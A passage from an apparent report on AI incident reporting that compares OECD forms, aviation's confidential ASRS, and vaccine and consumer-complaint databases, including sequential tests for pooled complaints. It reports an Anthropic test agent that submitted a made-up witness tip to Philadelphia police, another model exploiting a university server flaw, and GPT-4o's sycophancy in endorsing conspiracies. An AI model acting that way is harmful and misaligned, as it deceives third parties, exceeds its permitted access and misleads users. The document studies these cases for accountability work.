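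| Suspected cause | Instructions that left forms open (known), with the model's invention of a witness on top | Evidence on why it posed as a witness: Anthropic |
| Severity | Hazard (estimated) | Why the tip went to spam: the police |
| Affected parties | The police (known), possibly a victim's family (unknown) | Which murder it concerned: the police |
| Frequency | One false police tip (known) | Number of comparable cases and of test runs: Anthropic |
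| Action taken | Test stopped, live web access switched off for internal evaluations (known) | Results from the new blocking software: Anthropic |

Public sources cover the event itself fairly well, largely because two organisations with different interests described it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the affected organisations, partly at their own request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia's involvement became public because its police department chose to identify itself. If it had not, the public record would have mentioned only a sensitive form on an unnamed website, and no newspaper could have asked the department what happened to the tip.

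The frequency row is the weakest. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company's report omits the number of incidents it found, the number of transcripts it reviewed, and the share of runs in which such behaviour occurred. One false tip in a hundred website visits would call for a different response from one in ten million. Unlike the number of times a robotaxi meets a school bus, this denominator ought to be fairly easy to supply, because Anthropic should be able to count its own test runs.

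These gaps suggest a fourth marking, *withheld*, for facts that someone knows but has not disclosed. "Unknown" is right for the model's reasons for posing as a witness, if nobody can determine them from the logs. It would be misleading for the name of the murder case, which the police know and have not disclosed. They may have a good reason, such as sparing the family, but readers should be able to tell withheld facts from unknown ones.

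Filling in the mandatory OECD fields raises smaller problems. The type of harm is compulsory and has no "none" option, so a reporter has to enter harm that might have followed, such as damage to the reputation of whoever matched the description or to the public interest in solving murders. A police officer would probably tick "direct cause" for the system's relation to the event, because the model wrote and sent the text. An engineer might tick "human error", because people wrote instructions that left forms open. The form sensibly allows both at once, but a statistician who later counts "human error" cases won't know whose view the tick represents without checking the submitter's details.

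The case also shows a limit to public reporting. The school district in Austin had footage it could have reported, but the police in Philadelphia had only a message in a spam folder and no reason to suspect an AI company. For 72 days the only evidence of where the message came from was presumably in Anthropic's own logs. However well designed the form was, nobody could have filled it in until someone at Anthropic read those logs.

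### Flaws and incidents

A *flaw* is a weakness in a system that someone can demonstrate whether or not it has affected anyone. In the Philadelphia case, the incident was the tip of 18 July, and the flaw was the model's tendency to submit invented statements when its instructions did not rule them out. A researcher could test for that tendency on a dummy website without contacting the police.

One flaw can cause many incidents, as the flaw in Waymo's software did. An incident can also happen without any flaw in this sense. When the Kansas police lieutenant used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife, the cameras presumably read the plates correctly.

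The two kinds of report therefore need different fields. Engineers who receive a flaw report want to know which versions are affected and how to reproduce the behaviour, and they care little about the date or location. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard flaw report for outside researchers who test general-purpose AI. It borrows from the way security researchers report vulnerabilities in ordinary software. The OECD form can be used to report a flaw, since it accepts hazards and has an optional field for steps to reproduce the event, but most of its fields are for describing something that has already happened.

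Publication also works differently in security, where researchers usually tell the owner of a system about a flaw before they tell the public, because publishing it can show attackers how to exploit it. The same reasoning explains some of Anthropic's reticence. According to Rijo, one of the other cases in its report involved a model that exploited a software flaw on a university's server. Naming the university could have led others to try the same thing. That is a good reason to delay publishing some technical details, but not to withhold the number of cases, which would not help an attacker.

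Companies seem readier to invite reports of flaws than reports of harm. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety policies of eleven AI developers. Eight explicitly mentioned bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and six explicitly described channels for reporting problems more generally. The companies may do more than these policies describe. The Australian patient whose medical record falsely mentioned psychedelic mushrooms has no exploit to report for a bounty, and she may not know that her case is an instance of a flaw. A good record system would let an editor link her incident to the relevant flaw report, so she could see whether the developer had known about the problem before her appointment.

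### What a public discussion needs from the record

If Philadelphia's city council held a hearing on whether AI companies may run tests on the city's websites, members with a fully completed OECD form would know the industry code, the model's licence terms and which of the OECD's AI principles were relevant to the event. They would still lack several things they need to debate the question, which the OECD form and the template by Sidhu and colleagues either omit or do not reliably capture.

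One is an account from the people affected, in their own words. An affected person can submit the OECD form herself, under a submitter role that covers her. But if a company submits it, no field requires the company to ask her anything. Sidhu and colleagues make "nature of impact" mandatory, but the reporter writes that entry too. The Philadelphia department spoke of "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and a relative might be able to describe what a false lead does to a family, or might feel that it hardly matters because nobody acted on the tip. At present she may not know that the tip concerned her case. An editor would need her consent before publishing her account, and people who were harmed but prefer privacy should be able to leave the field empty.

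A record should also state the decision in dispute: what has to be decided, by whom, and by when. Technical forms are designed to record what caused an incident, but a council has to choose what to do about it. Here it could require companies to ask permission before they test on city websites, let them test without permission but require prompt notice, or pay for better filters. In their statement, the police already lean towards one of these options, since they demand safeguards that would stop such incidents from affecting city systems "without the city's knowledge". Without an open decision in the record, readers can learn about the event but have no obvious use for what they learn.

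Incident records should give more space to the operator's response. The OECD form has an optional field for action taken, with options such as mitigation and remediation. Sidhu and colleagues' template for initial and follow-up reports has no such field. Neither includes a field for the demand the company was answering, which readers need in order to judge the response. In Philadelphia, the police called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable" in a statement quoted by ABC News. Anthropic has switched off live web access in its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour, and *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) mentions a meeting between police officials and company representatives. If a record showed both the demand and the response, readers could check whether the company had also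 committed to telling cities sooner.

Records should also show what the parties disagree about. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of its cases as "minimal", while the police treat the matter as very serious. These positions are compatible. Both sides accept that the tip went to spam, but they disagree about how much a harmless outcome excuses a late discovery. More evidence won't settle that question, so it is a proper subject for a hearing, whereas better records could have settled the dispute in Austin over Waymo's fix. A field for disagreements could list each disputed claim, who makes it, and what evidence, if any, would decide it. This field matters even more when one company is the manufacturer, the investigator and the author of the report, as Anthropic was here.

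Finally, the record needs a summary that a person with no technical background can follow. Both forms have a free-text description, but no rule about who should be able to understand it. For Philadelphia it might read:

> An AI company was testing a program that uses websites by itself. The program filled in a police form for murder tips with a made-up sighting. The message went to spam, so no detective saw it. The company found out ten weeks later and told the police nine days after that. It has not published how often its programs did similar things.

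The person reporting an incident need not supply these five items. Perset and colleagues kept the mandatory fields to seven out of concern that a longer form would produce fewer reports, and a nurse who has just noticed a false entry in a patient's file should not have to define the decision in dispute before she can send anything. If each report has a number, as Sidhu and colleagues propose, the operator can add its response later, the affected person her account, and an editor the summary and the list of disagreements. That takes staff, and a city that wanted such a record for its own hearing would probably have to pay someone to compile it.

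## Confidential reporting in aviation: candour and public access

The false tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for ten weeks because the only evidence of where it came from was in one company's logs. Airlines had a similar problem in 1974. On 1 December that year, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control near Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

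The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to spread such warnings. NASA runs it, and people who design reporting systems for AI often cite it as a model. It gets frank accounts of mistakes by promising to hide the identities of the people involved, which limits what the public can do with the reports.

### From the cockpit to NASA

Anyone may report a safety problem to ASRS, but most reports come from people who fly or work in aviation. ASRS received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), an issue of the ASRS newsletter. Pilots sent 7,688 of them, flight attendants 2,022 and air traffic controllers 432.

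The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, pays for most of the system but never sees who reports. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA in the 1970s that if it wanted a reporting system, "you cannot be the recipient of the information". The FAA came to agree that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (2025). Most of the analysts who read the reports are current or former pilots, controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

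NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (2024) explains how NASA handles reports. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs fixing, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. They combine reports about the same event into one record, and may phone the reporter to clear up details. The reporter's name and address are on a detachable strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It then destroys the original report, so the returned strip is the only proof of who filed it.

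She may need that proof, because the protection from penalty has two parts. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. But the FAA may learn of the same violation from another source, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if she meets four conditions:

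- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event involved no crime or accident, and did not show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Reports of accidents and crimes get neither protection, and NASA forwards them with the names attached. The condition about intent is also enforced. AOPA's *Legal Briefing* describes a pilot who took off into cloud without alerting anyone, although other aircraft could have been coming in to land. He had reported to NASA, but a judge decided that his conduct wasn't inadvertent and suspended him for 240 days.

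### What the public can read

ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports, and the public can search a selection of them online, with names removed. When the news organisation InvestigateWest looked at the system some years ago, staff were fully processing and publishing only about 20% of reports, and the director said funding had been flat since 1997.

The published accounts are often much franker than anything in the AI Incident Database. In the August 2026 newsletter, a private pilot admits straying half a mile into controlled airspace near Monterey, California, for about a minute. He lists three causes, two of them his own errors, and suggests where to put a radio transceiver that might have prevented the incursion. In the same issue, a controller describes a near collision on the approach to Teterboro, a busy airport in New Jersey, and begs for a change to the airspace: "Controllers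 have been screaming about this for years."

A resident of Teterboro could take that account to a public meeting, but she would have trouble going further because NASA does not verify the reports, the newsletter prints no reply from the FAA, and she couldn't question the controller. In other reports, the editors replace airport names with codes such as "ZZZ", so a reader can't tell whether two reports concern the same place.

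The number of reports is also a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days, and the number has since grown about thirtyfold without a matching rise in danger. The annual total fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

The alerts provide better evidence that the system works. In 2023, ASRS warned the FAA that two charts showed a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, differently at a radio beacon in the Chicago control area. An FAA official confirmed the discrepancy and expected corrected charts by 5 October. NASA also says ASRS considerably influenced a 1981 rule against non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But ASRS can't order changes, so an airport or the FAA could ignore an alert.

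In practice, experts use the data more than the public does. Besides offering an online search, NASA has staff who will search the database on request. By NASA's count, they did this 230 times between 2014 and 2023, including 58 times for the FAA and 43 for airlines, but only 12 times for the media and 5 for individuals.

### What nine industries have in common

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The industries were nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The comparison uses seven dimensions, which also work as a description of ASRS:

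| Dimension | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Mostly pilots and aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss or harm | Anything short of an accident |
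| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, since NASA knows the name until it returns the strip |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and disclosure |

Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices about a system's other features. For example, a pilot who expects a fine won't volunteer her mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system.

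They favour collecting near misses, which they count as incidents, because near misses are much more common than events that cause harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also find a consensus that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

Their conclusion on anonymity depends on who reports. Fear of reprisal is a main reason individuals stay silent, even when their names would be kept confidential. But full anonymity makes it hard to ask follow-up questions, a problem ASRS avoids by keeping the reporter's name for a short time. A company that is legally required to report usually has to identify itself, at least to the authority.

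The choice of who receives reports follows a similar pattern. Regulators generally run the mandatory systems, and reports from the public seem to improve product safety, especially when the regulator can act on them. People who report their own errors more readily trust agencies without the power to punish. Such agencies also have less reason to discourage reports, whereas a regulator may worry that receiving many will make it look bad.

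A trusted receiver isn't enough to ensure participation, however. NASA runs a similar confidential system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it ineffective.

### Candour and the courts

As Hoefer observed, an honest account of a failure is useful both to engineers and to a plaintiff's lawyers. US guidance from October 2026 makes this conflict worse for AI, because following it would create records that a lawyer suing the developer would want to read. Hoefer reports that the guidance calls for developers to reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report, and that it sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with three federal agencies.

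Companies can respond by writing less down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how, after some cyberattacks, companies and their insurers have preferred lawyers to safety engineers and suppressed the findings of their own investigations. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Survey answers don't always match behaviour, but this one is consistent with the FAA's experience with pilots.

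Legal risk has benefits too. When US states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Removing all legal risk from reporting might therefore increase the number of failures as well as the number of reports.

Several proposals try to protect candour anyway. The most direct is a *safe harbour*, a legal promise that a company will not suffer for what it reports. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes one for AI developers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving companies that disclose near misses liability protection or credit with regulators for good faith. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* (2026), a White House task force has urged agencies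 to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents.

One objection is that a company could escape a penalty it deserves by filing a report, and that an injured person could lose her case. The risk depends on whether the law protects only the report or also the conduct it describes. If it protects only the report, a court can't read what the company wrote to the receiver, but the injured person can still use logs, witnesses and video. The physicians in the survey were asked about this narrower protection. If the law also protects the conduct, the injured person may have no claim.

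The FAA protects the report almost completely, but it waives the penalty for the conduct only if its four conditions are met. An AI company would find those conditions demanding. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, so a report to a separate receiver on the same day would just have met the ten-day limit, unless someone argued that the company should have noticed sooner. If a regulator had formally found that one of Waymo's cars committed a violation when it passed a school bus in Austin, the five-year condition would have ruled out a waiver for later incidents. A safe harbour for AI without such conditions would be considerably more generous than the aviation rule it was modelled on.

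Another proposal is to publish reports without identifying anyone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standard reports on AI agents avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough for each to contain a good number of cases. It also points to an EU aviation regulation that makes reporting compulsory but removes names and avoids punishing the reporter, so a confidential system need not be voluntary.

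This remedy would make public discussion harder. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of robotaxi operators, so a report of a driverless car passing a school bus in Austin would point to very few companies even with the name removed. To hide the operator, an editor would have to remove the city and perhaps the bus, which are the details parents in Austin would need to discuss the incident. Removing the narrative text would also remove the kind of detail that makes the Monterey and Teterboro accounts worth reading. The better compromise is probably to hide the reporting employee's identity but name the company and the product.

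The third proposal, a separate receiver, would collect reports about AI as NASA does for aviation. Its weakness is that a body with no power to punish usually has no power to demand an answer. NASA (2017) states that ASRS is not an accountability or enforcement system. This works in aviation because the NTSB publishes its findings on accidents and the FAA still enforces the rules when it learns of a violation from another source.

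AI has much less of this surrounding structure. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) finds that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports serious incidents or investigates them independently. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) call for compulsory company reports, voluntary reports, citizen reports and an independent investigation board, because each channel misses too much alone. In healthcare, for example, voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers voluntary sharing for near misses and warns that a broad duty to report could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. That worry is fair for minor anomalies, but if AI adopts confidential sharing without the public investigations that accompany it in aviation,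 citizens will hear about few of the mistakes that companies learn from.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The people who might report to ASRS are a small, well-defined group. NASA estimated their number at about 850,000, using figures from 2008, and most of them held an FAA certificate. They know the rules and the vocabulary, and they usually know when something has gone wrong. The Monterey pilot realised his mistake within about a minute and could name the airspace, the altitude and the radio frequency.

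People harmed by AI often can't get as far as filing a report. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. A pilot reporting that she entered the wrong airspace already knows what went wrong, whereas a rejected loan applicant may know only that the bank refused the loan. People affected by diffuse harms are the least likely to know that an AI system was involved. Yet Sidhu and colleagues point out that the discovery of some of these harms depends entirely on reports from the people affected, because developers and operators may be unable to detect them.

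The incentive to report doesn't carry over either. A pilot reports partly because the strip she keeps as proof of her report may save her licence. The loan applicant did nothing wrong and faces no penalty, so confidentiality protects her privacy but gives her no reason to report. She would want a correction or compensation, which a body like NASA can't provide.

Wei and Heim have other reasons to doubt that the aviation model suits AI companies. Competition discourages AI developers from sharing technical details, their products cause harm in many industries, and a relationship as close as the one between the FAA and the airlines could let companies capture their regulator. Aviation unions also help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions. The pilots' union was strong enough to choose who would receive its members' reports, whereas a safety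 tester at an AI company would have to accept whatever channel her employer or the government offered.

The model better suits people who work alongside AI systems and may share the blame when those systems fail. Much like a pilot, the remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no signals on knew which system was involved and could have explained what the screen showed and how long there was to decide. But remote workers have more to fear from an employer than from a regulator, so a promise like the FAA's would not be enough. The law would also have to bar companies from dismissing them for reporting.

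## Vaccine and consumer complaint databases: how many reports become evidence

Like the rejected loan applicant, a young man with chest pains a few days after a vaccination can describe one bad experience, which might be a coincidence. Two US systems take such reports from anyone. Health officials use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) to look for patterns across many reports. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs a complaint system that mainly gets each person an answer from the company.

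### One system for patterns, one for answers

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration jointly manage the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients may submit reports, and vaccine manufacturers and health professionals must. A report names the vaccine and the symptom and gives some details about the patient, but nobody has to show that the vaccine caused the symptom. If a symptom appears in reports about a vaccine more often than officials would expect, they investigate further.

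In early 2021, doctors began publishing cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had recently received a COVID-19 vaccine. A handful of cases could not show who was most at risk. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers later analysed VAERS reports together and found that the extra risk was among younger men.

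The CFPB, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, forwards complaints to the companies concerned. A company should reply within 15 calendar days, or within 60 if it needs longer. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the agency received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent nearly 6 million of them to more than 4,000 companies. The companies answered 99.6% on time. They closed 53% with only an explanation and 37% with some remedy other than money, such as a corrected credit report. Fewer than 1% of complaints ended in a payment, but companies reported payments totaling about $105 million.

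The duty to reply serves individuals far better than anything the AI Incident Database offers, since Richards and colleagues found only five official company responses there. But the duty covers one complaint at a time. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from patterns in the complaints. They blame the system's design, because several academic studies have found worrying trends in the same data.

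A complaint can steer an investigation without anyone crediting it afterwards, so the CFPB's complaint database may have more influence than can easily be traced. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) writes that federal investigators and regulators used the complaints to spot problems, as he did when he was a data reporter at ProPublica. The CFPB also describes the complaints as a way to assess risk at companies and decide where to act.

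Raw report counts are hard to interpret in either system. An archived CFPB page from 2016 advises readers to consider a company's complaints in the context of its size or market share. But adjusting for the number of customers doesn't account for differences in how likely people are to complain. Georgia has roughly 17 times as many people as Vermont, but its residents filed about 370 times as many complaints in 2025, or about 20 times as many per person. The quality of credit files surely doesn't differ that much between the two states. The national total was nearly 19 times higher than in 2019, almost entirely because of complaints about credit reporting, which made up 88% of the 2025 total.

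### What the public can still read

In June 2026 the CFPB attributed the surge to a combination of credit repair firms that use the complaint process as a business tool, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, and AI tools that can act for an individual. It said it can't rely on the complaints to show consumers' actual experiences until it fixes these problems.

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing the *narratives*, the accounts that consumers wrote in their own words and agreed to make public. It moved those it had already published to an online reading room for released government records, and it withdrew its charts of the data. It argued that the narratives are unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, that they do not always describe violations of the law, and that they needlessly harm companies' reputations. It still collects complaints and forwards them to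 companies.

Pluta (2026), in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*, disputes each reason. Companies could publish their own side next to a narrative, in a field they had asked for. The agency published a narrative only after the company had confirmed that the writer was a customer. The agency had never presented the complaints as a representative sample or as proof of illegal conduct. Pluta is defending his own work, but these points are about how the database worked, and the CFPB's announcement does not address the first two.

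Fifteen fields per complaint remain public, including the date, product, issue, company, type of company response and consumer's postcode, according to *CFPB Pulls 3M Complaint Narratives*, a newsletter from the data vendor Cobalt Intelligence. Anyone can therefore still count complaints about a lender.

The counts from the fifteen remaining fields are no more representative than the narratives were, because both come from people who complain, and the CFPB is right that those people are not typical customers. Without the narratives, readers also have less to help them interpret a sudden rise in complaints. A new kind of problem would appear first in the narratives, because a fixed list of issues covers only problems that somebody anticipated. None of the fifteen fields records whether software made a decision. If a borrower wrote that a chatbot had refused her a payment plan, the public could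 have read her account before August, but would now see only another complaint about her lender.

### A proposal for AI systems

Dai, Raji and two colleagues propose something closer to VAERS for AI, called *aggregated individual reporting*. Anyone affected by a specific AI system, including people who never chose to use it, can report experiences they consider harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and commits to acting if the combined reports show certain results.

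By this definition, the AI Incident Database doesn't qualify, because it collects separate news events about any AI system. Channels for reporting flaws usually don't qualify either, because engineers fix the flaws one by one. Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations with its Claude models to show how people use them, but it draws on chats in general, so it can't show which ones users found harmful. Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

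Much depends on who the administrator is:

| Administrator | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | OpenAI collects reports about ChatGPT | Knows when it changed the system and can change it back | Can narrow the scope, ignore the result or keep it private |
| A client organisation | A hospital collects reports about software it has bought | Can change how staff use the system and press the supplier | Does not own the system |
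| An outsider | A charity collects reports about a bank's loan software | Can go to the press or the courts | Sees little beyond the reports |

The proposal also rests on a political argument. Most attempts to make AI more democratic ask the public for input before release, for example on the rules a model should follow. Dai and colleagues compare this to an election after which nobody may complain. They argue that citizens consent to a government continuously and must be able to withdraw that consent, so people affected by an AI system need a way to raise problems together while it is running. The comparison with government suits the loan software better than ChatGPT, because a dissatisfied ChatGPT user can switch to another chatbot, but a loan applicant usually can't choose how a bank assesses her.

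They also suggest that combined reports could help to form a "general will", Rousseau's term for what a people wants as a whole. That seems too hopeful, because adding up complaints is closer to voting than to deliberation. People who complain never have to hear each other's reasons. One of their design options, having the administrator publish interim summaries, would help a little because people could see the leading concerns and respond to them. But aggregation mostly produces evidence that people can discuss elsewhere.

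### Testing as reports arrive

Someone has to decide how many reports make a pattern convincing enough to act on. An administrator who checks the totals every day will eventually see an alarming one by chance. An ordinary significance test doesn't account for this, because its error rate holds only for a single look at the data. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) uses sequential tests, which keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen level however often the administrator looks.

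The test compares the share of a system's users who are in a particular group, such as women over 65, with that group's share of the reports. The first share is μ⁰ and the second is μ. The administrator chooses a factor β in advance and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that μ is greater than β × μ⁰.

Suppose the group makes up 10% of users and β is 2. The administrator then tests whether the group's share of reports exceeds 20%. She keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by 1.8 for each report from a member of the group and by 0.8 for each report from anyone else.

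The score works like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1. If the group's true share of reports is exactly 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the game is fair. If the share is lower, the gambler loses on average. Either way, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so a score above 20 is evidence, at the 5% error level, that the group's share is above 20%.

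After 30 reports, 12 of them from the group, the score is 1.8¹² × 0.8¹⁸, or about 20.8, and the administrator raises the alarm. With 11 reports from the group, the score would have been only about 9.3. The 12 reports would be stronger evidence in an ordinary test run just once, after exactly 30 reports, because a group with a true share of 20% would supply 12 or more less than 1% of the time. The sequential test is stricter because the administrator may check the score after every report.

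The two multipliers come from the formula 1 + λ(x − βμ⁰), where x is 1 for a report from the group and 0 for any other, and λ is the size of the bet. The example fixes λ at 1, the largest bet Dai and colleagues allow. With a bet that large, the product of the multipliers grows reliably only if the group's true share is above about 27.5%, so they adjust λ after each report, which lets the test detect smaller excesses too. They also add the multipliers' logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same result.

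An administrator usually wants to test many groups at once, and each extra group adds another chance of a false alarm. The threshold therefore rises to the number of groups divided by the error level. For ten groups at the 5% level, the threshold is 200 instead of 20. Reaching 200 takes less than ten times as many reports as reaching 20 because the score grows by multiplication. If the group in the example kept supplying 40% of the reports, its score would pass 200 after about 53 reports.

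### What the test assumes

An alarm shows that a group is over-represented among the reports. Whether it also suffers more harm depends on how readily its members report.

Suppose that everyone in the example suffers harm equally often, but that members of the group are twice as likely to report it. The group would then file 20 reports for every 90 from everyone else, or about 18% of the total. That is below the 20% line set by β = 2, so the chance of a false alarm stays under 5%. If members were three times as likely to report, the group's share would be 25%, and with enough reports a test with adjustable bets would very probably raise an alarm even though the group is no worse off than anyone else.

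Dai and colleagues give a general rule for this. If the number of reports per harmful event in the group is at most b times the number in the whole population, an alarm means that the group's risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, for example, an alarm means that the group's risk is at least 40% above average. The administrator can't calculate b from the reports alone, and has to estimate it from other evidence or argue for a plausible limit.

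Underreporting is a bigger problem than noise. If members of the group suffered harm twice as often as other users but were half as likely to report it, they would supply 10% of the reports, the same as their share of users, and the test would not detect the extra harm.

The test also can't detect a harm that affects every group equally, because no group would be over-represented. VAERS officials can deal with this by comparing a symptom's overall frequency with its normal frequency, but they need to know how many people had the vaccine, a denominator like the miles driven by robotaxis. The test by Dai and colleagues needs only the make-up of the user population, not its size, but an outsider may be unable to get even that. A charity that collects reports about a chatbot would have to find out what share of the users are teenagers, and perhaps only the company knows.

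### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues first ran the test on the public COVID-19 reports in VAERS that mentioned myocarditis, in the order they had arrived. They sorted patients into 29 groups by age and sex and used government data on vaccination coverage for the denominator. They set β at 2, assuming that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate, and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm.

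The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. With β set to 3, the first alarm came on 5 April, after 80 reports. Dai and colleagues think the test might have identified the affected group with less data than researchers used.

This was a favourable case, however, because they knew which symptom to search for. They suggest that an administrator in 2021 could have learned where to look from the doctors' published cases. The test can speed up the second step, finding out who is affected, but somebody still has to notice the problem first.

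For mortgages, Dai and colleagues used 2019 data from three of the largest US lenders. Journalists had already found racial disparities in that year's loan approvals, even after allowing for applicants' finances. The study defined harm as being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them from about 183,000 refused applicants in 115 groups, defined by race, sex and age. They tested three scenarios, in which refused applicants with healthy finances complained more often than other refused applicants, equally often or less often.

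The table shows the average number of complaints before the first alarm. The number in brackets is the flagged group's true risk of harm as a multiple of the population average.

| β | Healthy applicants complain most | All refused applicants complain | Healthy applicants complain least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
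| 1.6 | 4,157 (1.82) | 2,714 (1.75) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The groups the test flagged first actually suffered at least 65% more harm on average, even when most complaints came from people the lender had good reason to refuse. A quicker, approximate test was less reliable. In one setting, it flagged groups whose risk was on average only 5% above normal.

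Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 protects lenders better against false accusations, but in the first column it multiplies the number of complaints needed by about 26. Statistical theory can't determine how many refused applicants should have to complain before a bank comes under suspicion. Applicants and lenders will disagree about this, and a public discussion could reasonably settle it before the first report arrives. Participants should also know that if two groups suffer equally, the test tends to take longer to identify the smaller one.

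The mortgage test was possible only because a federal law requires lenders to disclose data on their applicants, which the CFPB publishes every year. That open dataset supplied the denominator and let the researchers check whether the alarms were correct. The loan applicant who suspects a bank's software needs both other people's complaints and public figures on who applied.

### When reports about algorithms had an effect

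In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it had become *sycophantic*: it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. They posted examples in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had withdrawn the update by 29 April. The company's checks before release had missed the problem.

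Dai and colleagues think that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a crude form of aggregation, showing that many people had the same experience and agreed it was bad. The fix was also simple, and screenshots of a fawning chatbot are funny, which probably helped. At about the same time, Reddit users described relatives who had developed severe spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Major magazines and newspapers covered these stories, but Dai and colleagues found no OpenAI blog post that explicitly addressed them. Many of the cases had begun before the April update, so withdrawing it could not have solved them. Dai and colleagues speculate that a series of individual stories puts less pressure on a company than evidence of a pattern does.

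Researchers can find some patterns in public forum posts without a formal reporting system. A study of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit found that posts about using the model for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and that researchers could have spotted the trend almost as it happened. But without usage data, nobody can tell how much of the growth came from changes in how people used ChatGPT and how much from changes in what they posted about.

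Two other projects collected reports deliberately. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran a study in which people used a browser extension called RegretsReporter to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English were worst affected. FairFare collects pay data from drivers for ride-hailing apps to show how much they earn and whether the companies underpay them. Drivers used its statistics to organise, and Dai and colleagues credit it with directly influencing legislation.

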